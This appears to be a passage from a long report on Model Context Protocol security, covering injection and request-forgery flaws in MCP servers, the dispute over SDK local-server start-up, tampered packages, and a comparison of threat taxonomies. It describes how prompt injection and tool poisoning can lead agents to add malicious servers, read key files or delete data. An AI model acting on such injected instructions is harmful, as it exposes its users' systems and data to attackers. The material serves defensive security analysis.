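- 81 accepted authorization requests without PKCE or with a weak form of it.
- 72 did not show the user the redirect address on the consent page.

Together, these flaws can let an attacker receive the code after a user approves what looks like a familiar application. The researchers confirmed the faulty checks but did not take over real accounts.

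The 119 servers are not a fair sample of the 2,428 with OAuth. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, because others would have required manual setup. They also had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls. The sample may therefore lack the better-protected servers. Even so, the flaws were widespread among servers open to any client.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to developers lagging behind the specification. In roughly a year, MCP went from no authentication requirements to a detailed OAuth system, and many developers appear to have built only enough for clients to connect. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare older servers with newer ones, and PKCE had been in the specification for more than a year when their paper appeared.

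Ordinary OAuth services make similar mistakes even though they don't have to keep up with a fast-changing protocol. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the providers that supported PKCE, 43% could be made to accept a weaker exchange.

Lag is a weaker explanation for servers with no authentication. Developers had no standard method to adopt in 2024, but authentication is still optional under the current specification. Many of the public servers may also be recent. When Padilla repeated his scan after three days, he could no longer reach 193 of the 464 servers. Some may have been temporarily offline, but so much turnover suggests that many were short-lived projects put online without a security review.

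## Security flaws in server and client software

Even a server that checks every token has to use the arguments of a tool call to build operations such as a database query, an operating-system command or a request to another web address. Programmers have known for decades that they must check outside values at this point. In MCP the model supplies the values, so a developer can easily mistake them for internal data. But if the model has just read a stranger's web page or bug report, the stranger may in effect have chosen those values.

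The input schema gives little protection because it typically checks only that an argument is text, so it accepts a fragment of database code as well as an ordinary word like "otters".

Akamai used an AI-assisted tool to search about 300 official MCP servers for such flaws and published its findings on three of the servers. The researchers found that security varied widely, although they had expected all servers to share some baseline. It varied because the protocol leaves the connection between a server and its back end (the database or service behind it) to the developer. Meiri, also at Akamai, thinks the July 2026 revision leaves developers with even more of this work.

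In the table, the CVE number is the public identifier of each flaw:

| Server | Flaw | Affected versions | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | Database injection (CVE-2025-66335) | 0.6 and earlier | Released a patch on December 30, 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | No authentication and a weak query check (CVE-2026-49257) | 1.1.0 and earlier | Added optional authentication on October 14, 2025 |
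| Alibaba RDS | No authentication (CVE-2026-9680) | All | Declined to fix it |

### Queries and commands built from text

In a database injection, a caller sends a value that contains database code, and the server joins that value to its own query text. The database receives one piece of text and runs all of it. The usual fix is to send the query and the value separately, so that the database never treats the value as code. This generally doesn't work for table or database names, which are part of the query itself, so the server has to check them against a list of permitted names.

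Doris is a database for analyzing large amounts of data quickly. Its MCP server had more protection than most. It verified each caller's token, assigned a clearance level from public to secret, and ran a validator before each query. But it didn't check the database name, one of the query tool's five arguments. The server placed this name in front of the query, and the validator examined only the first part of the combined text. An attacker could therefore put commands where the name belonged, and Doris would run them.

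The attacker would need access to a client connected to the server. Akamai does not discuss prompt injection here, but an agent that reads text from outsiders and can query Doris might provide that access. The damage depends on the permissions of the server's database account. If the account can only read three tables, an injected command cannot read other tables or delete any, so Akamai recommends giving servers the fewest rights they need.

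StarTree's MCP server for Pinot, another analytics database, had a simpler check. It confirmed only that a query began with SELECT, the word that opens a request to read data, and did not limit which tables the caller could read. The behavior Akamai describes is reading any table, which is serious for a company that keeps user records in Pinot but falls short of the "full remote takeover of the database" that Akamai warns the flaw could allow.

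Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around an existing program, and some are vulnerable to command injection because they insert the caller's input into a shell command. If the input contains another command, the shell runs it with the server's permissions, which are often the same as the user's when the server runs on the user's own machine. Developers can prevent this by starting the program directly and passing the input as a separate argument. They still have to check the input, because some programs have options that start other programs.

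Client software can have the same weakness. In July 2025, DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote servers. The flaw let attackers run commands on the client's machine. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

### Servers that answer anyone

A second flaw made the weak query check in Pinot's server more serious. When an operator turned on HTTP, the server accepted connections from every network it was attached to without requiring credentials, so anyone who could reach the address could run queries. The combination received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

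StarTree added OAuth two weeks after Akamai first contacted it. According to Akamai, the open behavior affects releases before 2.0.0, but operators who upgrade still have to turn authentication on. The query check is still weak, and even with authentication on, a legitimate user may be able to read tables meant for someone else unless the database itself restricts access.

Alibaba's server supports RDS, its service for managing databases. The flawed component has one tool, which takes a question and returns the most relevant descriptions of the customer's tables. The tool requires no login, so an outsider could use it to learn the tables' names and structure, though the tool alone would not expose the records in them. Knowing the names and structure would help someone who had found another way into the database.

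Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" eight days after receiving it. Akamai then took the matter to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures, and was still waiting for a response when it published its findings. Until Alibaba changes the code, operators have to keep the component off public networks or put a login in front of it.

A 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool Anthropic created for testing servers, showed that even a program that runs only on a developer's own computer needs authentication. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in Anthropic's MCP Inspector tool*, the tool consists of a web interface, where the developer works, and a proxy that passes messages between the interface and the server under test. The proxy also starts the server if it is local.

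The proxy did not check that requests came from the interface. It would therefore launch commands for unauthenticated callers, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025). The caller could be on another machine, because a web page open in the developer's browser can sometimes send requests to local programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

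According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received the first report on March 26, 2025, and an independent one from Oligo Security on April 18. The public CVE entry followed on June 13. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Tenable, whose researcher Rémy Marot is credited with the discovery, put the tool's downloads at more than 38,000 a week. Its users were mostly developers, whose computers tend to hold source code and access keys. Anthropic invented MCP and also wrote the tool, so inexperience with the protocol cannot explain the flaw.

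### Requests from inside a private network

In server-side request forgery, an outsider induces a server to make requests on the outsider's behalf. Suppose a company's server has a tool that fetches web pages, and a user asks for one. If an outsider's text leads the model to supply a different address, the server may fetch a page from the company's internal network and return it. A firewall would have stopped the outsider from requesting that page directly, but this request comes from a machine inside the network.

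Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the researcher who described protocol pivoting, reported this flaw to five organizations that have since fixed it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the most detail on Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The Toolbox server did not properly restrict redirects, which send a program from one web address to another, and did not check the IP address it was about to contact. An attacker could therefore manipulate a path to direct the server's requests to internal systems. The flaw (CVE-2026-14540) has a severity of 8.0 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.

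Checking the text of an address isn't enough, because an attacker can own a domain name that points to a harmless IP address when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later. Google added a guard against this attack, called DNS rebinding, along with lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges.

The other four cases rest mainly on Mohiuddin's own account:

- JPMorgan Chase had a documentation server with two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, and the other fetched any address.
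- Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts.
- DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, had a server for the national open-data platform that fetched addresses other people had supplied.
- The city government of Tangerang, in Indonesia, fixed a flaw of the same type.

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He thinks the five fixes confirm this. JPMorgan's case supports him best because its developers introduced the flaw themselves. The AWS project they started from never fetched the caller's address.

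Request forgery was common in web applications long before MCP, so one would expect unrelated teams to make the same mistake in MCP servers. Mohiuddin was looking specifically for this flaw, and the five fixes do not show how many servers he examined without finding it. There is good evidence that the flaw recurs, but not that MCP makes it more common. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still have unresolved findings.

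Mohiuddin also wrote *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for internet engineers. It states that the MCP specification defines no binding security requirements. The claim is wrong about authorization, for which the specification has many such requirements, but closer to the truth about what a server does with an address or a database name.

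### How common the flaws are

The largest search for these flaws, by Oliveira and Fiser in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to read the source code of more than 19,000 open-source MCP servers. The first pass reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second kept just over 15,000 of them. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to a different model, which kept 438. They checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

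Of the confirmed flaws, 26% were database injections and 22.5% let an attacker run code. Another 19% were path traversals, in which a caller supplies a file path that leads outside the folder the server is supposed to use. Faulty authentication accounted for 7.5%. The researchers did not count servers without any authentication, because they considered that normal for MCP.

Most of the rejected reports did not account for the purpose of the code. For example, a model flagged an injection that let callers write to a database, but the server already allowed them to do that. An injection is a security problem only if it gives callers access they would not otherwise have.

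Oliveira and Fiser estimate that the collection contains about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They found that 4.1% of the sampled reports were genuine, but they seem to have multiplied this rate by the number of repositories instead of the number of reports. Multiplying it by the 15,000 reports gives about 610. The true figure could be higher, because the model that did the last automatic check may have discarded real flaws. If it missed 40% of them, which the researchers consider possible, the total would be around 1,000. A repository can also contain several flaws, so the share of servers affected is probably below the 4% they give.

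The same study found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories, compared with an estimate of at least 20% overall. This is weak evidence that AI tools cause the flaws, because the 20% is a deliberately low estimate and one of the signs, unused imports, appeared in half of all the repositories.

Copying the MCP project's official reference servers is not a safe alternative. Glama's *Security Policy*, a copy of the policy for those servers, describes them as educational examples that are not ready for production.

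### The dispute over starting local servers

A client has to start a local server before using it, so the official SDKs contain a function that runs a given program with given arguments. In April 2026, the company OX Security argued that this function was a critical vulnerability in MCP itself.

The researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users add their own MCP servers by supplying a start-up command. The application ran any command a user entered on its own server, and returned an error only afterward if the command had not started an MCP server. The researchers traced this behavior through a LangChain adapter to the official SDK.

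OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures stemming from this design choice and command execution on six live platforms. One was Letta AI, whose web page let users add only remote servers but whose backend also accepted local ones. OX's table lists ten affected products. Vendors had patched three (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), and Upsonic has the status "warning". For the other six, including GPT Researcher and the code editor Windsurf, the table shows only that OX had reported the flaw.

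OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. Alternatively, the SDKs could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on an option marked as unsafe. OX argues that one such change would protect every product built on the SDKs, without relying on tens of thousands of developers to each discover the danger.

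Anthropic declined, telling OX that the finding was not a vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. OX adds that Anthropic called the start-up method a secure default and made developers responsible for checking input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes this description to OX and notes that Anthropic did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment. ITPro reports that Anthropic did revise its security policy to advise caution with adapters for local servers.

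The protocol's maintainers had taken a similar position before the dispute became public. Cantina, a security company, quotes notes from the maintainers' meeting of March 31, 2026, that equate the local transport with "arbitrary local binary execution". The Model Context Protocol project's security policy says that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it, and that the SDK's local transport "is not a sandbox". The policy covers hostile servers and clients but does not address an outsider who can choose the start-up command.

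flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects replies from other developers who agreed with Anthropic. LangChain said that an application's author must check untrusted input, and FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, said that the specification calls for starting a process. Cursor said that the user must accept the change to the configuration file. The blog describes this agreement as a failure of imagination, but the developers may agree simply because the function in question is meant to start programs.

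Anthropic's answer about user permission is reasonable for a code editor that shows the user the new command and waits for approval, but it fits other cases less well. In Windsurf, according to OX, an injected instruction could get the agent to add a server to the configuration file without the user seeing what would change, and the new command then ran. (OX calls this attack "zero-click", although its account begins with the user copying a prompt from a malicious website.) On a hosted platform such as Letta AI, the person who approves the command may be the attacker, while the machine belongs to someone else.

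OX overstates the flaw's reach when it claims that every developer who builds on the SDKs inherits it, because an application that always starts the same server with the same arguments gives an outsider nothing to change. OX's proposed fixes also vary in strength. Flowise, a platform for building agents, already had a list of permitted programs, but OX's researchers bypassed it by using an option of one of those programs. VentureBeat presents a similar point as Anthropic's best technical argument, which is that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the problem one layer down.

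A list of complete, preapproved servers is harder to evade, because the user chooses an entry and never supplies a command. Cantina recommends this for companies, but it would be too restrictive as a rule for the SDKs, whose users include people writing new servers. The option marked as unsafe would avoid this restriction. It would not stop a determined or careless developer, but it would warn those who didn't know that a configuration field could run programs. Anthropic's published replies do not explain what would be wrong with it.

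### How OX Security counted exposed systems

OX's advisory puts the scale of the problem at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. It does not explain the last figure. According to VentureBeat, OX extrapolated it from the 7,000 servers, which assumes nearly 28 further systems for each one found.

The figure of 7,000 public MCP servers may be too low. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 services in late April 2026, after four days of scanning, and over 21,000 by May 6. But a public server is not necessarily vulnerable to this attack, which requires an application that starts local servers and lets an outsider influence the command that starts them. A remote weather service, for example, may never start another program.

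OX's count for Langflow is more informative. The company found 915 public installations of this product, which let visitors configure local servers without logging in, though the count includes any installation that its owner had protected in some other way. OX reported the flaw on January 11, 2026, and received a direct acknowledgment on March 18. The 200,000 figure is best read as a guess at how many systems use MCP, while the ten products and six platforms are direct evidence of the flaw.

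### Tampered packages and installers

People usually install a local server as a package from a public registry, and starting the server runs the package's code. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a trusted one, or take over a legitimate publisher's account. The attacker can also turn a harmless package malicious in a later update, which is called a rug pull.

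OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP directories to see how carefully they screen their listings, and nine accepted it. Its report, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, states that GitHub's registry blocked the submission. The test shows that an attacker could get a malicious server listed, but not how many people would install it.

The altered release of Cline in February 2026 is a documented case of a tampered package, although Cline is a client and not a server. The attacker used a stolen credential to publish the package under the right name in the right place, so avoiding lookalike names and unknown publishers would not have protected users who installed it. Users who had pinned their installation to an earlier version would not have received the altered one.

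Unofficial installers add another party that users must trust. They download a server and write its start-up command into the client's configuration for the user. An installer with a substituted package or command could do as much damage as a malicious server. Cantina reports that clients with one-click setup must show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and ask for approval first. This rule can expose a suspicious command but not a tampered package, because the same command can start either the original or the altered version.

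Cantina therefore also advises companies to specify exact package versions and sources, and to avoid commands that fetch the newest version at each start. This protects against malicious updates but also delays security fixes. A developer who had pinned MCP Inspector to a version before 0.14.1 would have kept the flaw until someone updated the pinned version.

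## What the threat taxonomies identify

A threat taxonomy sorts the known ways a system can fail into defined categories. A company that wants to connect an agent to its payment system cannot assess every published attack, but its reviewers can check the system against each category. Researchers who use the same categories can compare their counts. The categories also show which problem each recommendation, such as those from the NSA, is meant to solve.

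Since early 2025, researchers and companies have published at least nine taxonomies that cover MCP. They include many of the same attacks and differ mainly in how they sort them, for example by who causes a threat or what would stop it.

### Who causes a threat, and when

Hou and colleagues sort threats by their source and by the phase of a server's life in which they originate. In the four phases, a developer creates the server, someone publishes and installs it, agents use it, and its operator maintains it. The researchers divide each phase into four activities. In the operation phase, when agents use the server, these are interpreting the user's request, fetching outside data, running tools and managing sessions.

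They list sixteen threats:

| Source | Threats | Phase of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | Lookalike server names, tool name conflicts, self-promoting descriptions, tool poisoning, rug pulls, shadowing, command injection and backdoors | Creation |
| External attacker | Tampered installers | Deployment |
| External attacker | Indirect prompt injection | Operation |
| Malicious user | Credential theft, sandbox escape, abuse of tool chains, unauthorized access | Operation |
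| Security flaws | Vulnerable versions, privileges that outlast an update, configuration drift | Maintenance |

"External attacker" has an unusually narrow meaning here because it excludes hostile developers who publish servers. These developers are neither the user nor the operator of the agent, so at least nine of the sixteen threats are external attacks in the ordinary sense. "Security flaws" fits poorly in a list of attacker types, since a flaw is not a person.

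Threats often originate in an earlier phase than the one in which they cause harm. A developer writes a poisoned tool description while creating the server, but the damage occurs when an agent uses it. Hou and colleagues argue that defenders should look at the creation phase. Five of the sixteen threats originate when the developer declares what the server can do, which includes naming and describing its tools. This suggests inspecting those declarations first.

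The phases are less distinct than they appear in the table. Hou and colleagues assign rug pulls to the creation phase, but in their example the developer releases a harmful update after users have come to trust the server, which seems more like maintenance. They assign credential theft to the phase in which tools run, but the weakness they describe arises during installation, when the user stores a key in a plain-text settings file.

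To show that the threats are feasible, the researchers built a test server for each one and connected it to their own host in an isolated environment. They did not measure success rates. In the tool-poisoning demonstration, the model tried to read a key file but failed, and the researchers simulated the transmission to the attacker. This attempted theft is weaker evidence than the leaks that other researchers have produced in finished products.

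### Attack or accident

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) begins by distinguishing security from safety. A security failure involves unauthorized access or modification, while a safety failure is an unintended harmful outcome. The paper combines this distinction with three properties that computer security traditionally protects: integrity (data and behavior are not improperly altered), confidentiality (private data stays private) and availability (the system keeps working).

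| Property | Security failure | Safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Someone tampers with a tool or poisons its description | The model misunderstands a tool and gives it the wrong arguments |
| Confidentiality | A fake server collects data or access tokens | A tool with overly broad access puts private data into the context or a log |
| Availability | An attacker exhausts a server's resources | An agent repeats the same calls in a runaway loop |

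Gaire and colleagues point out that security breaches and safety failures can lead to each other. An attacker might breach security by planting a document in a company's knowledge base, and the model might then wrongly infer that it has permission to delete a database, which is a safety failure. In the other direction, a model that invents an argument for a tool call may send confidential data to a public log, where an outsider can find it. An analyst could classify either incident under both categories.

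Cisco, a networking and security company, uses the same two words differently. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as helping AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, but the safety part of its taxonomy is a list of 25 categories of harmful content. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder is a safety failure for Gaire and colleagues, but it produces no harmful content. Counts of "safety incidents" under the two systems would therefore not be comparable.

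### The attacker's goal and the remedy

Cisco's taxonomy covers AI systems in general and sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. It has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One objective is to hijack an AI system's goal, and direct prompt injection is a technique for doing so. A separate part of the framework lists 14 types of MCP threat in four groups.

Grouping techniques by objective helps a company decide what to test first. A bank, for example, can pick the objectives that would hurt it most and test the techniques listed under them. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to a single objective but acknowledge that techniques often serve several. A team that tests only the techniques listed under its chosen objectives could therefore miss others that serve the same objectives.

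*MCP-38* sorts its 38 threats by the kind of remedy they need:

| Category | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | Check tool names and remove instructions from descriptions |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | Isolate outside content in the host |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | Signatures and authentication, or secure coding for ordinary web flaws |
| Access control and logic drift | Enforce rules on the agent while it runs |
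| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

The researchers arrived at this list in four phases. They first divided MCP into four surfaces (the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server) and considered what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They then compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks and earlier papers. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and a surface, and split any that covered different mechanisms or needed different remedies. Next, they dropped every candidate if they found no documented evidence that the attack had worked. Finally, they sorted the rest by remedy.

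The evidence requirement is a strength because threats are easy to invent on paper. But a laboratory demonstration is enough to meet it, so not all 38 threats have necessarily affected users. *MCP-38* presents two cases as real-world incidents. One, in which an agent leaked private GitHub repositories, appears to be the attack that Invariant Labs staged on a demonstration account. The other is the critical flaw in mcp-remote, for which the paper describes possible damage but identifies no victim.

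The sorting by remedy also fails in the identity and supply chain category, which includes request forgery and similar web flaws that signatures do not prevent. The researchers acknowledge that these flaws need secure coding instead, so the category combines two kinds of threat that need largely different fixes.

*MCP-38* also labels each entry with categories from STRIDE, a widely used scheme whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For example, it labels the confused deputy as tampering and elevation of privilege, and credential theft as spoofing and information disclosure. It adds labels from two top-ten lists by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, one for applications built on language models and one for agents.

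These labels let a company add MCP to its existing risk register without learning a new system, but they are coarse. Rug pulls fall under several items on the OWASP list for agents, with no single best match. A reviewer who sees only the label "spoofing" will not learn that the remedy is to compare the current tool description with the approved one.

Knowing what kind of remedy a threat needs doesn't determine who should apply it. For example, a registry, a gateway or a host could each check a tool description for hidden instructions. *MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts threats by where defenses have to be enforced, and finds that none of the six earlier works it compares does so. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) comes fairly close by using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into seven layers, including data operations, deployment infrastructure and the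 wider ecosystem of agents. A particular team is often responsible for a layer, but a layer can include several programs, so it may not identify which program should enforce a defense.

The main taxonomies compare as follows:

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Source and phase of origin | 16 threats | Protocol documentation and test servers |
| Gaire and colleagues | Security or safety, and the property harmed | Grid of six cells | Published research and incidents |
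| Chang and colleagues | Attacker's objective | 19 objectives and 40 techniques, plus 14 MCP threat types | Gaps in existing frameworks |
| *MCP-38* | Remedy | 38 threats in five categories | Specification, existing frameworks and documented attacks |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Phase, with a risk rating | 12 risks in three phases | Specifications and design documents |

### Likelihood times impact

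Most of these lists do not rank threats by priority. Anbiaee and colleagues try to, applying the same ratings to four protocols: MCP; Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents that delegate tasks to one another; Agora, in which agents negotiate their own message formats; and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives each agent an identity that others can verify cryptographically.

The researchers follow a guide to risk assessment from the US standards agency NIST. They identify the sources of threats and the weaknesses those sources could use, then estimate likelihood, impact and overall risk. Their twelve risks are weaknesses in a protocol's design, arranged by phase:

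| Phase | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creation and configuration | Weak identity checks; unprotected registration files; names that can collide; no baseline security policy |
| Operation | No verified link between a tool and its provider; too little control over shared data; excessive or long-lived permissions; no limits on requests |
| Update and maintenance | Old credentials that stay valid; rollback to vulnerable versions; unverified updates; dependencies that change without coordination |

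Likelihood (L) and impact (I) each receive a score of 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The risk is their product, R = L × I, which the researchers convert back into a level:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 1** | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

The numbers only indicate order, so a likelihood of 3 does not mean three times as likely as a likelihood of 1. Anbiaee and colleagues use the product only to look up the level.

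One example is the missing link between a tool and its provider, which the same researchers examined in their wrong-provider experiment. Their criteria for high likelihood include a design that does not validate where a component came from. MCP requires neither a signed tool description nor an identifier tied to the provider, so L is 3. Their criteria for high impact include the execution of malicious or unauthorized tasks, such as running an attacker's payment tool, so I is also 3. The product is 9, a high risk.

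The same weakness scores lower in A2A. A2A authenticates the connection but does not require proof of an agent's claims about itself. This meets the criterion for partial protection, so L is 2. The damage generally stays with the affected agents, so I is also 2. The product is 4, a medium risk.

A small difference in judgment can change the risk rating. For uncoordinated changes in MCP software, the paper describes incompatibility without a total loss of service, which suggests an impact of 2. It bases the likelihood on servers running different versions and being developed separately. An analyst could reasonably rate that likelihood medium or high, so the risk could be 4 (medium) or 6 (high).

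Overall, Anbiaee and colleagues find that no protocol is at low risk throughout creation, operation and updates. MCP and Agora carry high risk during operation and updates, while A2A is mostly at medium risk. ANP does best during creation because of its verifiable identities.

The researchers acknowledge that no incident data support these ratings because the protocols were too new and had too few public deployments. They rely on specifications, expert judgment and whether each protocol makes a protection mandatory, optional or unavailable. This is a normal way to assess a design before people use it widely, but the ratings are only as reliable as the analyst's reading of the design.

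At least two of the readings are doubtful for MCP. The paper says that agents share their whole context with tools. This probably overstates the risk, because under the protocol's design principles a server receives only what it needs, unless an attack gets the model to send more. The paper also says that a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, would contain the damage from excessive requests. This understates the risk, because MCP does not supply a sandbox.

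### One name collision in five taxonomies

Suppose again that an assistant uses a company archive and a public web server, both of which offer a tool called `search`, and that a query meant for the archive goes to the web server. The categories that best fit this event depend on the intentions of the web server's operator:

| Taxonomy | Hostile operator | Honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Tool name conflict, caused by a malicious developer during creation | No exact place |
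| Gaire and colleagues | Security failure, as server shadowing | Safety failure, as an accidental leak |
| *MCP-38* | Semantic manipulation, or identity and supply chain | Semantic manipulation, if it counts at all |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Names that can collide, or no verified link to the provider | The same two risks, with an accidental cause |
| Chang and colleagues | Communication compromise, through impersonation of a component | No attacker's objective to assign |

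Hou and colleagues attribute tool-name collisions to malicious developers and suggest adding the server's verified name to each tool's name. But honest developers also cause many collisions. The classification also follows the life of a single server, while these collisions occur when a host merges the tool lists of two servers, both of which may have nothing wrong with them.

*MCP-38* lists name collisions under semantic manipulation, where it calls for checks that names are unique. It lists tool squatting, in which someone occupies another tool's name, under identity, where it calls for signatures. The two remedies are not interchangeable, because a prefix for each server would have sent the query to the archive, but a valid signature on the web server's tool would not have.

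Gaire and colleagues' distinction is useful to an investigator because a log would contain the same messages, a `search` request and a plausible answer, whether the operator is hostile or honest. The distinction matters little to the host's developer, though, since the same fix prevents both the attack and the accident.

Only Anbiaee and colleagues assign a level of risk, and they tested the weakness as well as describing it. But they rate the protocol rather than a particular connection, so a collision that reveals trivial information gets the same rating as one that diverts a payment. Cisco's approach shows this difference better because a company starts with what it most needs to protect, but it is of little use when nobody intended harm.

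### Failures without an attacker

Two failures that need no attacker come up repeatedly in this literature. Version skew means connected components run different versions. Configuration drift means a system's settings gradually depart from the secure ones its operator intended. For instance, an administrator might open a server to the whole company network for a test and forget to restrict access again.

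Hou and colleagues classify configuration drift as a security flaw in the maintenance phase. They also say good version control supports compatibility testing between clients, but none of their sixteen threats is a plain incompatibility. Their entry for vulnerable versions covers old software with known security flaws, not an old client that cannot connect to a new server.

Anbiaee and colleagues cover accidents most fully. They recognize three sources of threats: malicious people, compromised agents, and accidental causes such as configuration errors, version skew and dependency drift. They judge likelihood by how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how exposed it is, which makes sense for an attack. But the chance of a mismatch between two non-malicious programs depends on how often each one changes and whether anyone tests them together.

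Gaire and colleagues' safety column also covers accidents, but most of their examples involve a model that misunderstands something or acts too freely. A modern client and a legacy server can fail to connect before the model does anything. The resulting lack of service fits their availability row, but that row doesn't describe a protocol mismatch between two pieces of ordinary software.

*MCP-38* starts from what an adversary could do, so it includes an accident only if an attacker can exploit it. One of its category names misleadingly contains the word "drift", which refers to an agent moving away from the user's goal under an attacker's influence, not to settings changing through neglect. Cisco's objectives also presuppose an attacker.

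The sixteen threats also omit honest programming errors, which is more surprising. Hou and colleagues describe command injection as malicious code that someone hides in a server or in a library it uses. The developers of Apache Doris's server, however, had written a validator and overlooked one argument. Such an error fits one of the sixteen threats, vulnerable versions, only after someone has discovered it. The official SDKs' failures to enforce certain rules have no clear place in the list, even though thousands of servers may share those failures.

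A company could use all of *MCP-38* as a checklist, find no way for an attacker to get in, and still have a client that pays an invoice twice when the connection breaks.

### Claims to completeness

Several of these papers claim to be comprehensive or the first of their kind. Gaire and colleagues say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first academic survey to systematize the risks of MCP. It dates from December 2025, but Hou and colleagues' sixteen threats were public by October. *MCP-38* aims to unify the earlier lists into a superset.

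Some of the papers support such claims with a table that compares them with earlier work. Cisco's framework is the only one in its table with a "yes" for all seven criteria. Anbiaee and colleagues' paper is the only one of 19 with a tick in every column, and *MCP-38* is the only one in its table rated "full" for its attention to MCP. Each team chose the criteria and filled in the table itself, so these comparisons mostly show what each team considered important.

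The length of a list depends partly on how finely it divides threats, so length is not a good measure of coverage either. *MCP-38*, for example, splits any threat that has two mechanisms or needs two remedies. *MCPXKIT* has 31 types of attack in four categories, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has nearly forty threats in twelve categories, but these counts do not prove that Hou and colleagues missed half of the threats.

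Categories also overlap within a single paper. Anbiaee and colleagues list fifteen threats from the literature and then derive their twelve risks. A name collision could fall under impersonation or tool poisoning among the threats, and under colliding names or missing provider links among the risks.

The names are inconsistent too, as *MCP-38* notes about "name collision" and "shadowing attack". Even common terms change their meaning from one paper to the next:

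| Term | Hou and colleagues | Anbiaee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions cause harm once the model uses the tool | A misleading name or description gets the model to choose the tool |
| Shadowing | One server's tool imitates or interferes with another server's | An attacker changes the output after the model has chosen the right tool |

Anbiaee and colleagues' definition of "tool poisoning" is close to Hou and colleagues' definition of "preference manipulation". Two surveys of the same servers could therefore report different rates of "tool poisoning" and both be correct.

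Clear definitions would reduce the problem, but someone also has to check that people apply them consistently. A simple test would be to have two analysts categorize the same fifty incidents separately, then compare the results. The comparison would have to allow for chance, since two people who pick one of three risk levels at random will agree a third of the time. This literature shows little sign of such testing. Anbiaee and colleagues rely heavily on judgment in their ratings, but do not report that a second group rated the protocols independently.

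### Categories overtaken by the July 2026 revision

The five main taxonomies all describe versions of MCP from before July 2026. Hou and colleagues include hijacked sessions in their entry for unauthorized access. *MCP-38* has an entry for replay attacks and session hijacking, which it attributes to the lack of protection tying a session to its owner. The current version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions. These entries remain relevant to the many servers that still support older versions, but a reviewer has to know which version a server uses before applying them.

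Some statements were already out of date when they appeared. Gaire and colleagues write that MCP relies on access control between processes, unlike web services that authenticate callers through headers. But the specification had added OAuth rules for web connections nine months before their paper appeared. Anbiaee and colleagues say that "MCP v1.2" added authentication, but the specification has no version of that name.

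The revision also created problems that did not exist when these lists were written, such as requests whose header and body conflict, altered or reused `requestState` strings, and leaked task IDs.

Some of the older categories fit these cases better than others. The replay half of the *MCP-38* entry still covers a `requestState` string submitted twice. Gaire and colleagues' broad category for crafted MCP messages easily covers the conflict between header and body. Hou and colleagues' closest match for that conflict is unauthorized access, but the contractor who gets past the gateway has neither hijacked a session nor impersonated anyone. Broad categories seem more likely to still apply after the protocol changes, but they give a reviewer less guidance on what to look for.

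Chang and colleagues say they will update Cisco's taxonomy as new threats appear, and *MCP-38* is labeled version 1.0, which suggests that its authors expect to revise it. Until these taxonomies cover the July revision, anyone using one to review a current server has to add the newer problems by hand.

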